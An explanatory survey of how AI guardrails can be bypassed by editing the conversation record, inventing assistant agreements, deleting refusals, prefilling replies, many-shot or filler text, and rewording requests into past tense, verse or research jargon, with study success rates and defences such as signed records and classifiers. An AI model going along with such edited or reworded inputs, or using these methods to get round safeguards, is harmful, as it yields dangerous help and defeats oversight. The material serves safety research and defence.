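# Can AI guardrails be bypassed by editing the conversation record or rewording the request?

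## What a guardrail is, and which parts of the conversation the user controls

Chat models such as Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT continue the text they are given. Their makers do not want them to help with some tasks, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help, whether it is trained into the model or built around it. The best-known guardrail is refusal, in which the model declines a request because of its training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give harmful help anyway.

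Some jailbreaks require heavy computation, but others only require the user to change what the model reads by deleting a refusal from the saved conversation, rewording the request, or asking again. How well such changes could work depends first on what the model reads before it answers, who can alter that text, and which other checks run alongside the model.

### A record that the model reads from the top each time

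A chat model keeps no memory between replies. By default, other companies' software that connects to Claude sends the full conversation with every request, according to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless", which means that nothing carries over from the last one. The model's only information about what happened earlier is the conversation record, which contains both sides' earlier messages, so a past refusal can affect later replies only as text in that record.

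A harmless example is a restaurant that puts a recipe assistant on its website. Every conversation record begins with the restaurant's instruction to help with the house dishes but never reveal that the red sauce contains star anise. A customer asks for the secret ingredient, the assistant declines, and the customer tries again.

| State of the record | What the model reads before its next reply |
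|---|---|
| Refusal in place | The instruction to keep the star anise secret, the customer's question, the assistant's refusal, and the question once more |
| Refusal removed | The instruction and the customer's question, as if nobody had asked before |
| Request reworded | The instruction and a question from a customer who reacts badly to some spices and wants to know which ones are in the sauce |

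With the refusal deleted, the record no longer contains a refusal for an answer to contradict. But the instruction and the model's training are unchanged, so a model that declined this question once may well decline it again. Deleting the refusal removes only whatever extra influence it had on the next reply, and only experiments can measure that influence. The reworded request raises a different difficulty, because a customer with an allergy has an excellent reason to ask, but a rival restaurant can type the same sentence.

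The user may also be able to add messages. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that they can write such messages themselves. This has legitimate uses, such as showing the model sample answers in the right format, but it means a record can contain assistant messages that no assistant wrote. History editing is changing, deleting or inventing earlier messages before the model reads them. Anthropic no longer allows a related technique in its newer models. Models up to Claude 4.5 let a developer write the first words of the reply and have the model continue from there, but later models return an error.

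Official guidance can recommend editing the record after a refusal, so an edited record is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered an automatic block, or to clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Without a remedy like this, one false alarm would spoil a long, legitimate conversation.

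### Who holds the record

A client-held record is stored on the user's side, and the user's software sends it back with each request. A server-held record stays with the provider, so the user cannot rewrite it directly. This difference matters most for history editing. In Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, traces one such attack to systems that accept whatever history the client supplies. He exempts ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which keep their records on the server.

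Developers can now often choose where the conversation history is kept. OpenAI lets them manage it themselves or leave it on OpenAI's servers, where a stored response lasts 30 days by default. Moving the record to the server changes who can alter it, but the model still works from the whole text. Even when a developer chains new requests to stored responses, OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input on every turn. Anthropic is testing a server-held version with threads that expire five minutes after the last request.

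Coding agents, which read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer, mostly store the conversation record on that same computer. Anthropic's Claude Code saves each command-line session, including any refusals, as a transcript file in a folder under the user's home directory, and loads the conversation from that file when the user resumes. *Session Management in Codex CLI* (2026), an independent guide, describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's Codex.

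Microsoft's two remedies are to keep some of the history on the server, or to sign it with a secret key and check the signature when it comes back. Anthropic already signs Claude's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form, but the ordinary text of a reply has no such protection in the format Anthropic documents. Neither remedy helps much with open models, which anyone can download and run, because whoever runs the model controls all of its input.

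Besides editing the record, a user can reword the request by changing its style, tense or stated purpose. They can also persist, asking again in the same conversation with the refusal still in the record, or start a new session, which clears everything except the standing instructions. Of these methods, only editing the record requires the client to hold it. The restaurant's customer cannot change the assistant's messages but can reload the page, and signing the messages does not prevent that. If deleting a refusal works no better than starting over, locking the record will protect against little besides invented messages.

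### The layers, and the text each one sees

Trained refusal is the innermost layer. Developers reward a model for declining certain requests until it does so on its own. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) point out in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* that such training suppresses what a model has learned without removing it, so a jailbreak can still bring it out. Whether the model refuses depends on the whole conversation record, including any parts the user has altered.

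Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge harmful. An input classifier reads the request before the model replies, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers invited by Anthropic found weaknesses in both. Some got past the input classifier by scattering fragments of a request through harmless material, while others got past the output classifier by having the model answer in stand-in words that mean nothing without the question. In the restaurant example, an output classifier that checks for star anise would pass a reply about "the eight-pointed one" if the customer and assistant had already agreed on that nickname. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the reply,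 as it is written, together with the conversation that led to it. It can therefore connect the nickname to the message that introduced it.

Cunningham and colleagues also train probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside the model as it processes the conversation, instead of the text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can screen all traffic with almost no extra computation and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

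On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If a user deletes a refusal but leaves the request in the conversation, the classifiers can therefore flag the request again. If a classifier stops the model before it has written anything, there is no refusal to delete, and the developer's software receives an empty answer and a code for the reason. Deleting refusals is therefore a way to influence the model's own judgement, and the classifiers still apply.

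Another model may still answer a blocked request. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request about computer attacks goes from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and usually gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software developers have to switch this rerouting on, and once a conversation has moved, its later requests go straight to the weaker model for about an hour to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. For this, the provider stores only a fingerprint of the conversation and the name of the model that took over, both outside the conversation record.

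Account measures reach furthest because they extend beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists detection after the fact and disruption of threats as layers on top of trained refusals and classifiers. OpenAI gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a model that refuses more, and it uses more context when monitoring high-risk users. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, when the company finds an offence that merits a ban, it may close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Starting a new session doesn't remove these measures, but a new identity might, which is presumably why OpenAI looks for new accounts.

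### Refusals that come too late

A classifier that reads a reply as the model writes it can stop the reply halfway. If the user is also receiving the text as it is written, the first half is already on their screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat this fragment as incomplete and discard it. An honest developer will do so, but an attacker has no reason to. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe an alternative: checking the finished answer before the user sees any of it, which makes the user wait.

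The same thing happens across messages, where a refusal protects only what the assistant hasn't already revealed. If the assistant names the star anise in one reply and refuses in the next, the refusal protects nothing. If it lists eleven of the sauce's twelve ingredients and declines to name the last, a good cook can probably work it out. Task splitting, where a user divides a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, exploits late refusals because the assistant may have given much of the help before any request looks worth refusing.

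Yes-or-no scoring hides partial leaks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 3,312 single-message tests on three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they scored each attack as a success or failure, 22.6% succeeded. When they gave partial credit for partial leaks, the figure rose to 52.7%. The higher figure measures severity rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, but it shows that many attacks counted as failures still leaked something.

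### How to read an attack success rate

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks consists of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers under a given attack, according to a stated judge and within a stated number of tries. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that", or another AI model. Using a different judge or number of tries can change the rate greatly, even if the model and the attack stay the same.

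*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly asked a model forbidden questions without using any attack. The measured success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a second model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand. The phrase search wrongly counts a reply as a success when it rambles or dodges the question, neither refusing nor helping.

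Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect of a faulty judge into a formula. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Say an attack truly works 5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also passes 10% of failures. The reported rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, nearly three times the truth. For rare events, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real successes.

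The number of tries matters just as much. If one try succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r, and N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − r)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^N.

If the recipe assistant reveals the secret ingredient, star anise, in 5% of fresh sessions, a customer who opens 50 of them has about a 92% chance of learning it. At 1% per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one attack 392 responses per request and the other attack only one. The first attack was rated better because its success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for the other.

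Simply repeating a request can appear to work as well as a sophisticated attack. The same researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model from Meta, and drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the wording unusually random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, with a similar but not identical judge. The 83% is partly due to the choice of requests, which included questions as tame as how to use adult dating apps. Still, a jailbreak tested with many tries should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries, and many published jailbreaks have never been tested against it.

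Judge errors also accumulate over retries. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, 50 tries will produce at least one false success for about 64% of the requests that the model never answered.

The formula can be badly wrong because real tries are not fully independent, partly because requests differ. If a model answers one request in ten half of the time and never answers the other nine, the average success rate per try is 5%, as before, but 50 tries will succeed on only 10% of the requests, not 92%. Any spread in r across requests lowers the total below what the formula gives for the average, which is why *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as unknown and models it with a distribution instead of a single value.

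Tries within one conversation also share a record. The second request arrives with the first refusal above it, which may make the model more likely to refuse again, though it may not if the user has found a better argument. If the developer has switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, repeating the same text should bring much the same answer each time, so 50 tries are little more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the chance that the next try succeeds. The provider discourages repeated tries by making them expensive. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before any answer, including those flagged for biological harm, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. Every blocked request also counts against the customer's rate limit, and an account with enough of them may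 be stopped before its 50th try.

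## Experiments that alter the conversation record

A user who can edit the conversation record can add an agreement the assistant never gave or delete one of its refusals. Researchers have tested both, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. Earlier messages clearly affect whether a model refuses, but it is less clear whether editing them works better than opening a new session.

### Adding an agreement that never happened

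Microsoft published the simplest of these experiments in March 2025. Russinovich and his colleague Ahmed Salem inserted an invented message in which the assistant offered to help, then had the user accept. They tried this on 18 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The 11 tasks ranged from a recipe for the poison ricin to a profane rant about inflation. (Microsoft's blog post also gives the total as 11 but leaves one task off its list, a scene depicting date rape.) The researchers tried each task up to five times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked every output by hand.

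Only the two Llama 2 models refused all 11 tasks, while the newer Llama 3.1 models completed every one. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, completed six, and the five it refused included the recipes for ricin, methamphetamine and pipe bombs. Most successes came on the first try, so allowing five tries explains little of the result.

The paper gives no success rates for the same requests without the invented message. Many models would probably write a sweary rant, or a story in which one man cuts another in a fight, if a user just asked, so their success on those tasks is weak evidence that the invented message works. Success on the ricin recipe is much harder to explain without it. Llama 2's resistance may also be narrower than it looks, since Chouldechova and colleagues often got answers from its 7B version through repetition alone, although some of their requests were much tamer.

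These results are now dated. Anthropic retired the only Claude model in the test, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2026, according to *Claude Platform*, its log of changes to its developer service. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes closest to a retest. It compares three ways of making the same harmful request. The first asks directly. The second puts a long build-up and the request into one user message. The third presents the same build-up as an invented conversation in which the assistant has already been going along with the user. On every model tested, the invented conversation worked best, followed by the single message and then the direct request, with wide gaps between them.

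Much of the effect therefore comes from the content of the build-up, which the user can supply without editing the assistant's messages. Presenting that content as the assistant's own words adds to the effect, but how much is uncertain, because the method develops its attacks as conversations and they may work less well when put into a single message.

A standard test for tampered records now exists, but it doesn't measure refusals. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) describes 15-turn conversations in which the first four turns are genuine, the tampering happens at the fifth, and the last ten show how the model behaves afterwards. The tampering introduces false premises in subjects such as basic arithmetic. A version with harmful requests would show how long an invented agreement keeps affecting a model, which a test of a single reply can't show.

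### Taking out refusals and warnings

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, tested what happens when an attacker edits the record during a conversation. They had one AI model question another over several turns. After each reply, the attacking model rewrote all of its remaining questions. It also deleted exchanges in which the target kept refusing and cut safety warnings out of the target's answers.

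The method succeeded 82.1% of the time on average across six models and all of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, compared with 66.3% for the next-best method. Success ranged from 39.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95% on GPT-4o. An AI judge scored the answers, and only the top score counted as a success. How answers were scored greatly affected the results. One rival method averaged 8.9% with the AI judge and 96.7% with a search for refusal phrases.

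The headline figures combine the effects of editing the record and rewriting the questions. To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues ran 50 requests with and without each change.

| Target model | Neither | Record editing only | Question rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
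| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

Averaged over the six models, editing the record raised success by about 6 percentage points, whether or not the questions were also rewritten. Rewriting the questions raised it by about 18 points. Each of the 50 requests counts for 2 points, so the fall on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single request and several of the gains are only two requests. Still, editing raised success in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests a real but modest effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect came from the missing refusals or the missing warnings.

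Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the record more tightly in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Their attack ran for up to seven turns, kept replies in which the target model at least partly complied, and replaced refusals with harmless stand-ins. It also softened the wording of each request and gave the model a professional role to play. On 50 HarmBench requests, its success rate was 74.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94.5% against GPT-4o and 96.1% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. X-Teaming, an earlier method that relies more on trying many lines of questioning, reached 94.3% on GPT-4o, so high success rates evidently don't require such careful control of the record.

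Li and colleagues then removed parts of their attack one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and the 100 requests in another public collection, JailbreakBench. The full attack succeeded on 94% of requests. Removing the conversation history, so that the model saw each question alone, lowered the success rate by 25.5%. Switching off retries, which left refusals in the record, lowered it by 19.7%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these drops are percentage points or proportions, but either way, roughly 70% of requests still succeeded without the history and roughly 75% with the refusals left in. Having fewer tries may account for some of the second drop.

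Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether refusals carry over. They kept the last question fixed and inserted a refusal at different points earlier in the conversation. The model complied less often wherever they put the refusal, and the effect was strongest when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening. They show these results in a chart without giving figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the direction is clear.

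### Why earlier messages affect refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. The model therefore tends to keep helping if the record shows the assistant helping with a task, and to refuse again if the assistant has just refused. Safety training works against the tendency to keep helping, but much of its effect is on the opening words of the reply.

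Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, explain what happens when a user writes those opening words. Normally, the model chooses its first token from the probabilities

P(y₁ | x),

where x is the request and y₁ the first token of the reply. If the user fixes the first k tokens, the model's first free choice comes from

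P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ),

where ŷ₁ … ŷₖ are the user's words. Safety training makes a refusal very likely at the first token. It may do much less to make one likely after several words of agreement.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, but goes on to help in 95% of the cases where it opens by agreeing. Without intervention, it helps in about 0.01 × 0.95, or roughly 1% of cases. If the user writes an agreeing opening for it, it helps in 95% of cases, although the model itself is unchanged. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stated the remedy in the title of their 2024 paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Microsoft's invented message works less directly, by making the model more likely to choose an agreeing first word itself.

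Li and colleagues looked for the same change inside Llama 3 8B. Earlier research had found a pattern in models' internal numbers that accompanies refusals, and shown that suppressing it stops a model from refusing. For a plain harmful request, the pattern's strength at the model's last layer was 2.35. After one turn of their attack it was 0.13, and by the third turn it was about zero. Nearly all of the drop came in the first turn, before the attack had much of a record to edit, so the role and the softened wording probably caused most of it.

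#### Many examples in one record

In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker puts a long series of harmful questions and answers before the real request. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to answer the real request in the same way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represented one fixed harmful question as they added examples before it. With one example, the model's internal state was close to its usual state for harmful requests. With 2, 4 and 8 examples it moved steadily away, and with 16 it was among the states for harmless ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning, in which a developer changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Reading N harmful examples, they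 argue, shifts the internal state for question x by about

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ,

where the sum runs over the N examples. Lᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the answer in example i, each ∇ gives the effect of a small change in the weights, and η is the size of the training step. The shift is therefore the one that a small amount of training on the same examples would cause, though it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the record.

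This is a useful analogy, but it doesn't prove that the model does any such training. The derivation assumes this from the start by defining the state after reading the examples as the state after a training step. The formula also divides by N, so it averages the examples instead of adding them up. It therefore doesn't explain why 16 examples move the model further than two, unless the step size also grows.

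SafeEnd, Chen and colleagues' defence based on this idea, doesn't depend on the formula being right. It adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request. They tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, against many-shot attacks and three other kinds of attack, including one where the user escalates gradually without editing anything. They report that it substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a late refusal has a strong effect. The user can't delete the example because the provider adds it after the user's text.

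#### Length without harmful content

The examples may not need to be harmful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, placed up to 128,000 tokens of text, about as much as a long novel, before 50 clearly harmful requests. Their main tests used Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals more than harmful ones did. On the Llama 3.1 models, meaningless placeholder text also weakened refusals more than harmful examples did. Repeating a single harmless example hundreds of times weakened refusals too.

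Refusals weakened when the record was 512 to 1,024 tokens long, recovered as it grew longer, and weakened again near the maximum length. When the record contained ordinary prose instead of questions and answers, refusals first weakened at longer lengths, mostly between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

All of the filler tests also began with an instruction that assigned the model a secret role. When Kim and colleagues replaced that instruction with an innocuous one in their tests of harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the record was close to its maximum length. The filler clearly made a manipulative instruction more effective, but it is still unknown whether harmless filler would have much effect without one.

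These results don't fit easily with Chen and colleagues' account. If harmful examples work like training on harmful answers, nonsense shouldn't work just as well. Kim and colleagues suggest that a long run of examples teaches the model to answer whatever comes next, regardless of content. Both accounts could be partly right, since Chen and colleagues traced the shift over at most 16 examples, while Kim and colleagues tested up to thousands. The difference matters a lot to providers, because a filter that looks for harmful examples would catch a standard many-shot attack but miss placeholder text with the same number of tokens.

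### Does editing beat a new session?

If the refused request was the first message, deleting it and the refusal gives the model the same input as a new session, so any difference in its answer is due to chance. Editing can have an advantage over a new session only if the record contains other material the user wants to keep, or if the user adds some.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that keeping a model's earlier cooperative replies in the record can help an attack. Their attack succeeded on 94% of requests when the record held cooperative replies without refusals, and on roughly 70% when the model saw each question alone. But the model was small and old, and its cooperative replies were answers to an attack that was already working. When the refusals were left in the record, the attack succeeded about as often as it did with no record, so in this test the earlier cooperation roughly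 offset the refusals.

*ContextualJailbreak* also tests direct requests with no earlier messages, which is close to starting a new session, and the invented conversation worked much better than these. However, this comparison only shows the effect of adding messages, not deleting them. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Microsoft tested a condition in which the attacker started over.

No published study appears to have compared leaving a refusal in the conversation, deleting only the refusal, and opening a new session, using the same requests and the same number of tries. Without that comparison, the best guess is that deletion matters little for a single question and more in long conversations. A coding agent's session may contain hours of useful work when the model refuses a request, and starting again would mean losing that work or pasting in a summary. Even there, the 6-point average in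 Tang and colleagues' table suggests that deletion gives a modest advantage.

### Locking the record

Microsoft's proposed signatures would work well against invented messages, because a user without the provider's secret key couldn't sign words the assistant never wrote. Deletions are harder to detect. If the provider signs each message separately, the messages that remain after a refusal is deleted all still have valid signatures, so the signature has to cover the whole sequence. Even then, a user could cut the record back to just before the refusal, and the shortened record would pass because it was once the complete conversation. Keeping the record on the server prevents this only if the provider also stops users from continuing from an earlier point, which would remove a convenient way to correct mistakes.

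Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe a partial check for edits to the conversation record in Claude Fable 5.2. If a developer's software changes an earlier message and then sends back Claude's hidden reasoning from a later turn, the request fails. Fable 5.1 already did this by default for accounts opened since the end of August. The check covers only requests that include the reasoning, so it doesn't authenticate the whole record. The entry gives no reason for the check, and safety may not be the purpose.

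Sources other than the user and the assistant can also add text to a record held on a server. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) reports that apps connected to ChatGPT could add text to the conversation on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Five of the models treated the added text as tool output, while GPT-5.2 Thinking treated it as a user message. The researchers ran the apps only in their own accounts. Their result doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement that ChatGPT resists invented assistant messages, because the apps added new text and didn't rewrite old replies. But it does mean that storing the record on a server doesn't guarantee where all its text came from.

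Anthropic only recently stopped letting users write the start of Claude's reply. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique for getting answers in a fixed format or keeping Claude in character. Anthropic wrote in its change log that support ended with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, but gave no reason.

The change blocks the most direct way to exploit shallow safety training, but it applies only to the very end of the record. Developers can still invent earlier assistant messages, as Microsoft's attack does, so the format of the newer Claude models doesn't rule that attack out. Whether it would still work on them depends on their training and classifiers.

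Filters outside the model help regardless of who wrote the conversation record. Tang and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to the last question of their attacks on GPT-4o mini, and the success rate fell from 94% to 74% on 50 requests. The gain was limited, but the tool checked only that question, without the earlier conversation needed to understand it.

### When the user holds the model

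None of these measures can constrain someone who has downloaded a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because that person controls everything the model reads, including the first words of its reply. Microsoft suggests changing such models so that they reject records without a valid signature. But if the model runs entirely on the user's computer, the key that signs its genuine replies has to be there too, where the user could get it. The user could also remove SafeEnd's extra example as easily as any other text.

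Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much this control helps an attacker. They took 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried 23 kinds of opening words in five variants each. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without any opening words, to match the number of attack attempts. Two AI judges scored the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if both rated the answer as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. Their scores don't establish whether the instructions would work.

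Repetition alone got harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 for 83% of the requests, but it worked much less often on Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next. The best single kind of opening raised the success rate to 74% on GLM-4.7 and to over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the standard version of Qwen3-Next. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds of opening succeeded on nearly every request with nearly every model.

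The main exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings better, but openings written for a particular model made attacks succeed even more often. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and among the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models the larger ones did worse.

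## Experiments that reword the request

Users who can't edit the conversation record can still reword their requests. Researchers have tested rewordings that range from a change of tense to a long discussion in specialist vocabulary. In nearly every test, models answered some reworded requests that they had refused when asked plainly. It is harder to say how often this happens, because testers usually allow many rewordings but only one plain request, and a reworded request may no longer ask for quite the same help.

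### Small changes of wording

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, changed little except the tense. They took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past, as if the restaurant's customer asked what cooks used to put in the red sauce. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They also used a second judge, Llama 3 70B, and repeated the test in the future tense. These are the results for six of their ten models:

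| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, second judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

Having 20 tries helped the attack, but a single past-tense question already succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. Repeating requests without rewording them was far less effective. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4o the same 100 requests unchanged, 100 times each at a moderate level of randomness, and only 3% of them ever produced a harmful answer.

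The past tense probably explains only part of the effect. Questions about the future worked less well, but on most models they still worked far better than direct requests. The rewording also turned many instructions into questions, so an order to write something became a question about how people had written such things. Models may treat a question as a request for knowledge even when they would refuse the matching instruction.

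Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly wanted to know whether refusals hold up against ordinary questions not written to evade them. They automatically generated about 1,000 related questions for each request. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original requests, but for 89% of them it gave a harmful answer to at least one related question.

This result is easy to misread. According to the summary published with Addepalli's 2025 talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, GPT-4o complied with over 90% of the reworded requests. In fact, it gave harmful answers to about 36 of every 1,000 rewordings, or 3.6%. An attacker who picked ten of the rewordings at random would succeed on at most about

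1 − (1 − 0.036)^10 ≈ 31%

of the requests. The true figure would be lower because the successes cluster: 68% of the requests had ten or more rewordings that worked, but only 8% had 100 or more.

Paraphrasing alone, without exploring related questions, eventually worked on GPT-4o for 67% of the requests. In a check on GPT-3.5, rewordings closer to the original worked less often. GPT-4o mini judged the answers but was given the reworded question instead of the original, so some successes may be harmful answers to a somewhat different question.

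### Verse and softer restatements

Larger changes of style work too. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and sent each one to 25 models as a single message. The requests covered areas including weapons of mass destruction, computer attacks and manipulation. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and requests converted into verse by a standard instruction about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above those for prose, and for some companies' models the success rate exceeded 90%.

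The 43% figure is more informative because it comes from applying the same standard instruction to every request. The researchers selected the hand-written poems, and a skilled poet who knows what tends to work can do better than an ordinary user. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), which explores the same idea in Portuguese, notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed in December 2025.

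An attacker may not need to think of the new wording. Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Self-HarmLLM*, had a model restate a harmful request in softer terms, then sent only the restatement to a new session of the same model. They tried 110 requests once each on three small or old models and had people judge the answers.

With a few examples of how to restate a request, the success rate rose from 5% to 33% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 2% to 15% on Llama 3 8B. On a small DeepSeek model, it fell slightly, from 44% without the attack to 41% with it, though the study's summary gives the 41% as the attack's best result.

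The method often failed before the second session began. On GPT-3.5, people judged that only 51 of the 110 restatements had kept the harmful aim while hiding it, and the model gave harmful answers to 36 of those 51. Softening a request enough to avoid a refusal can also remove what made it harmful, and researchers who don't check for this will count answers to harmless questions as successful attacks. Kim, Park and Choi call their work a "toy-level" study, but few larger studies separate the success of the rewording from the model's response so clearly.

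### Specialist language

Claiming to be a researcher is an old way to get around refusals, and it often fails on recent models. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real specialist material works better than a bare claim. They gave Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro the summary of a scientific paper, discussed it briefly, and then asked one of eight harmful questions. A paper from the same field as the question generally weakened refusals more than a paper from another field. A paper about jailbreaks weakened refusals across most fields, perhaps because safety researchers routinely discuss all kinds of harm.

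Hung and colleagues used that last finding to build an automated attack called JARGON, which discusses safety research with the model for a few turns and then presents the harmful request as part of the discussion. On the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 100% of the time on six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the earlier methods they tried reached 59% on GPT-5.2, 48% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24% on Claude Opus 4.5.

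These figures reflect repeated attempts and answer selection as well as rewording. The attack holds up to six conversations about each request and tries eight versions of each harmful question. If two of the four turns in each conversation contain the question, the attack gets up to 96 chances per request. DeepSeek-V3.2 also picks the answer it judges most harmful during the attack, so its mistakes tend to favour the attack. When Hung and colleagues allowed only one version of each question, success fell to 54% on GPT-5.2 and 79% on Llama 4 Scout. It stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so extra versions can't explain that result.

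A smaller test helps separate the effect of rewording from that of the preceding discussion. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Hung and colleagues compared a plain harmful request, the same request after a discussion of research, and a reworded request after the same discussion. They measured how much attention (the weight given to each earlier word) the model gave to the harmful words. Adding the discussion changed this little, but also rewording the request reduced it a lot. This fits the tests of long filler text, where the clearest effects also depended on a manipulative instruction and not on length alone.

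### Why rewording works

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways safety training fails. They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may add a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses the request. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, which pushes it towards complying.

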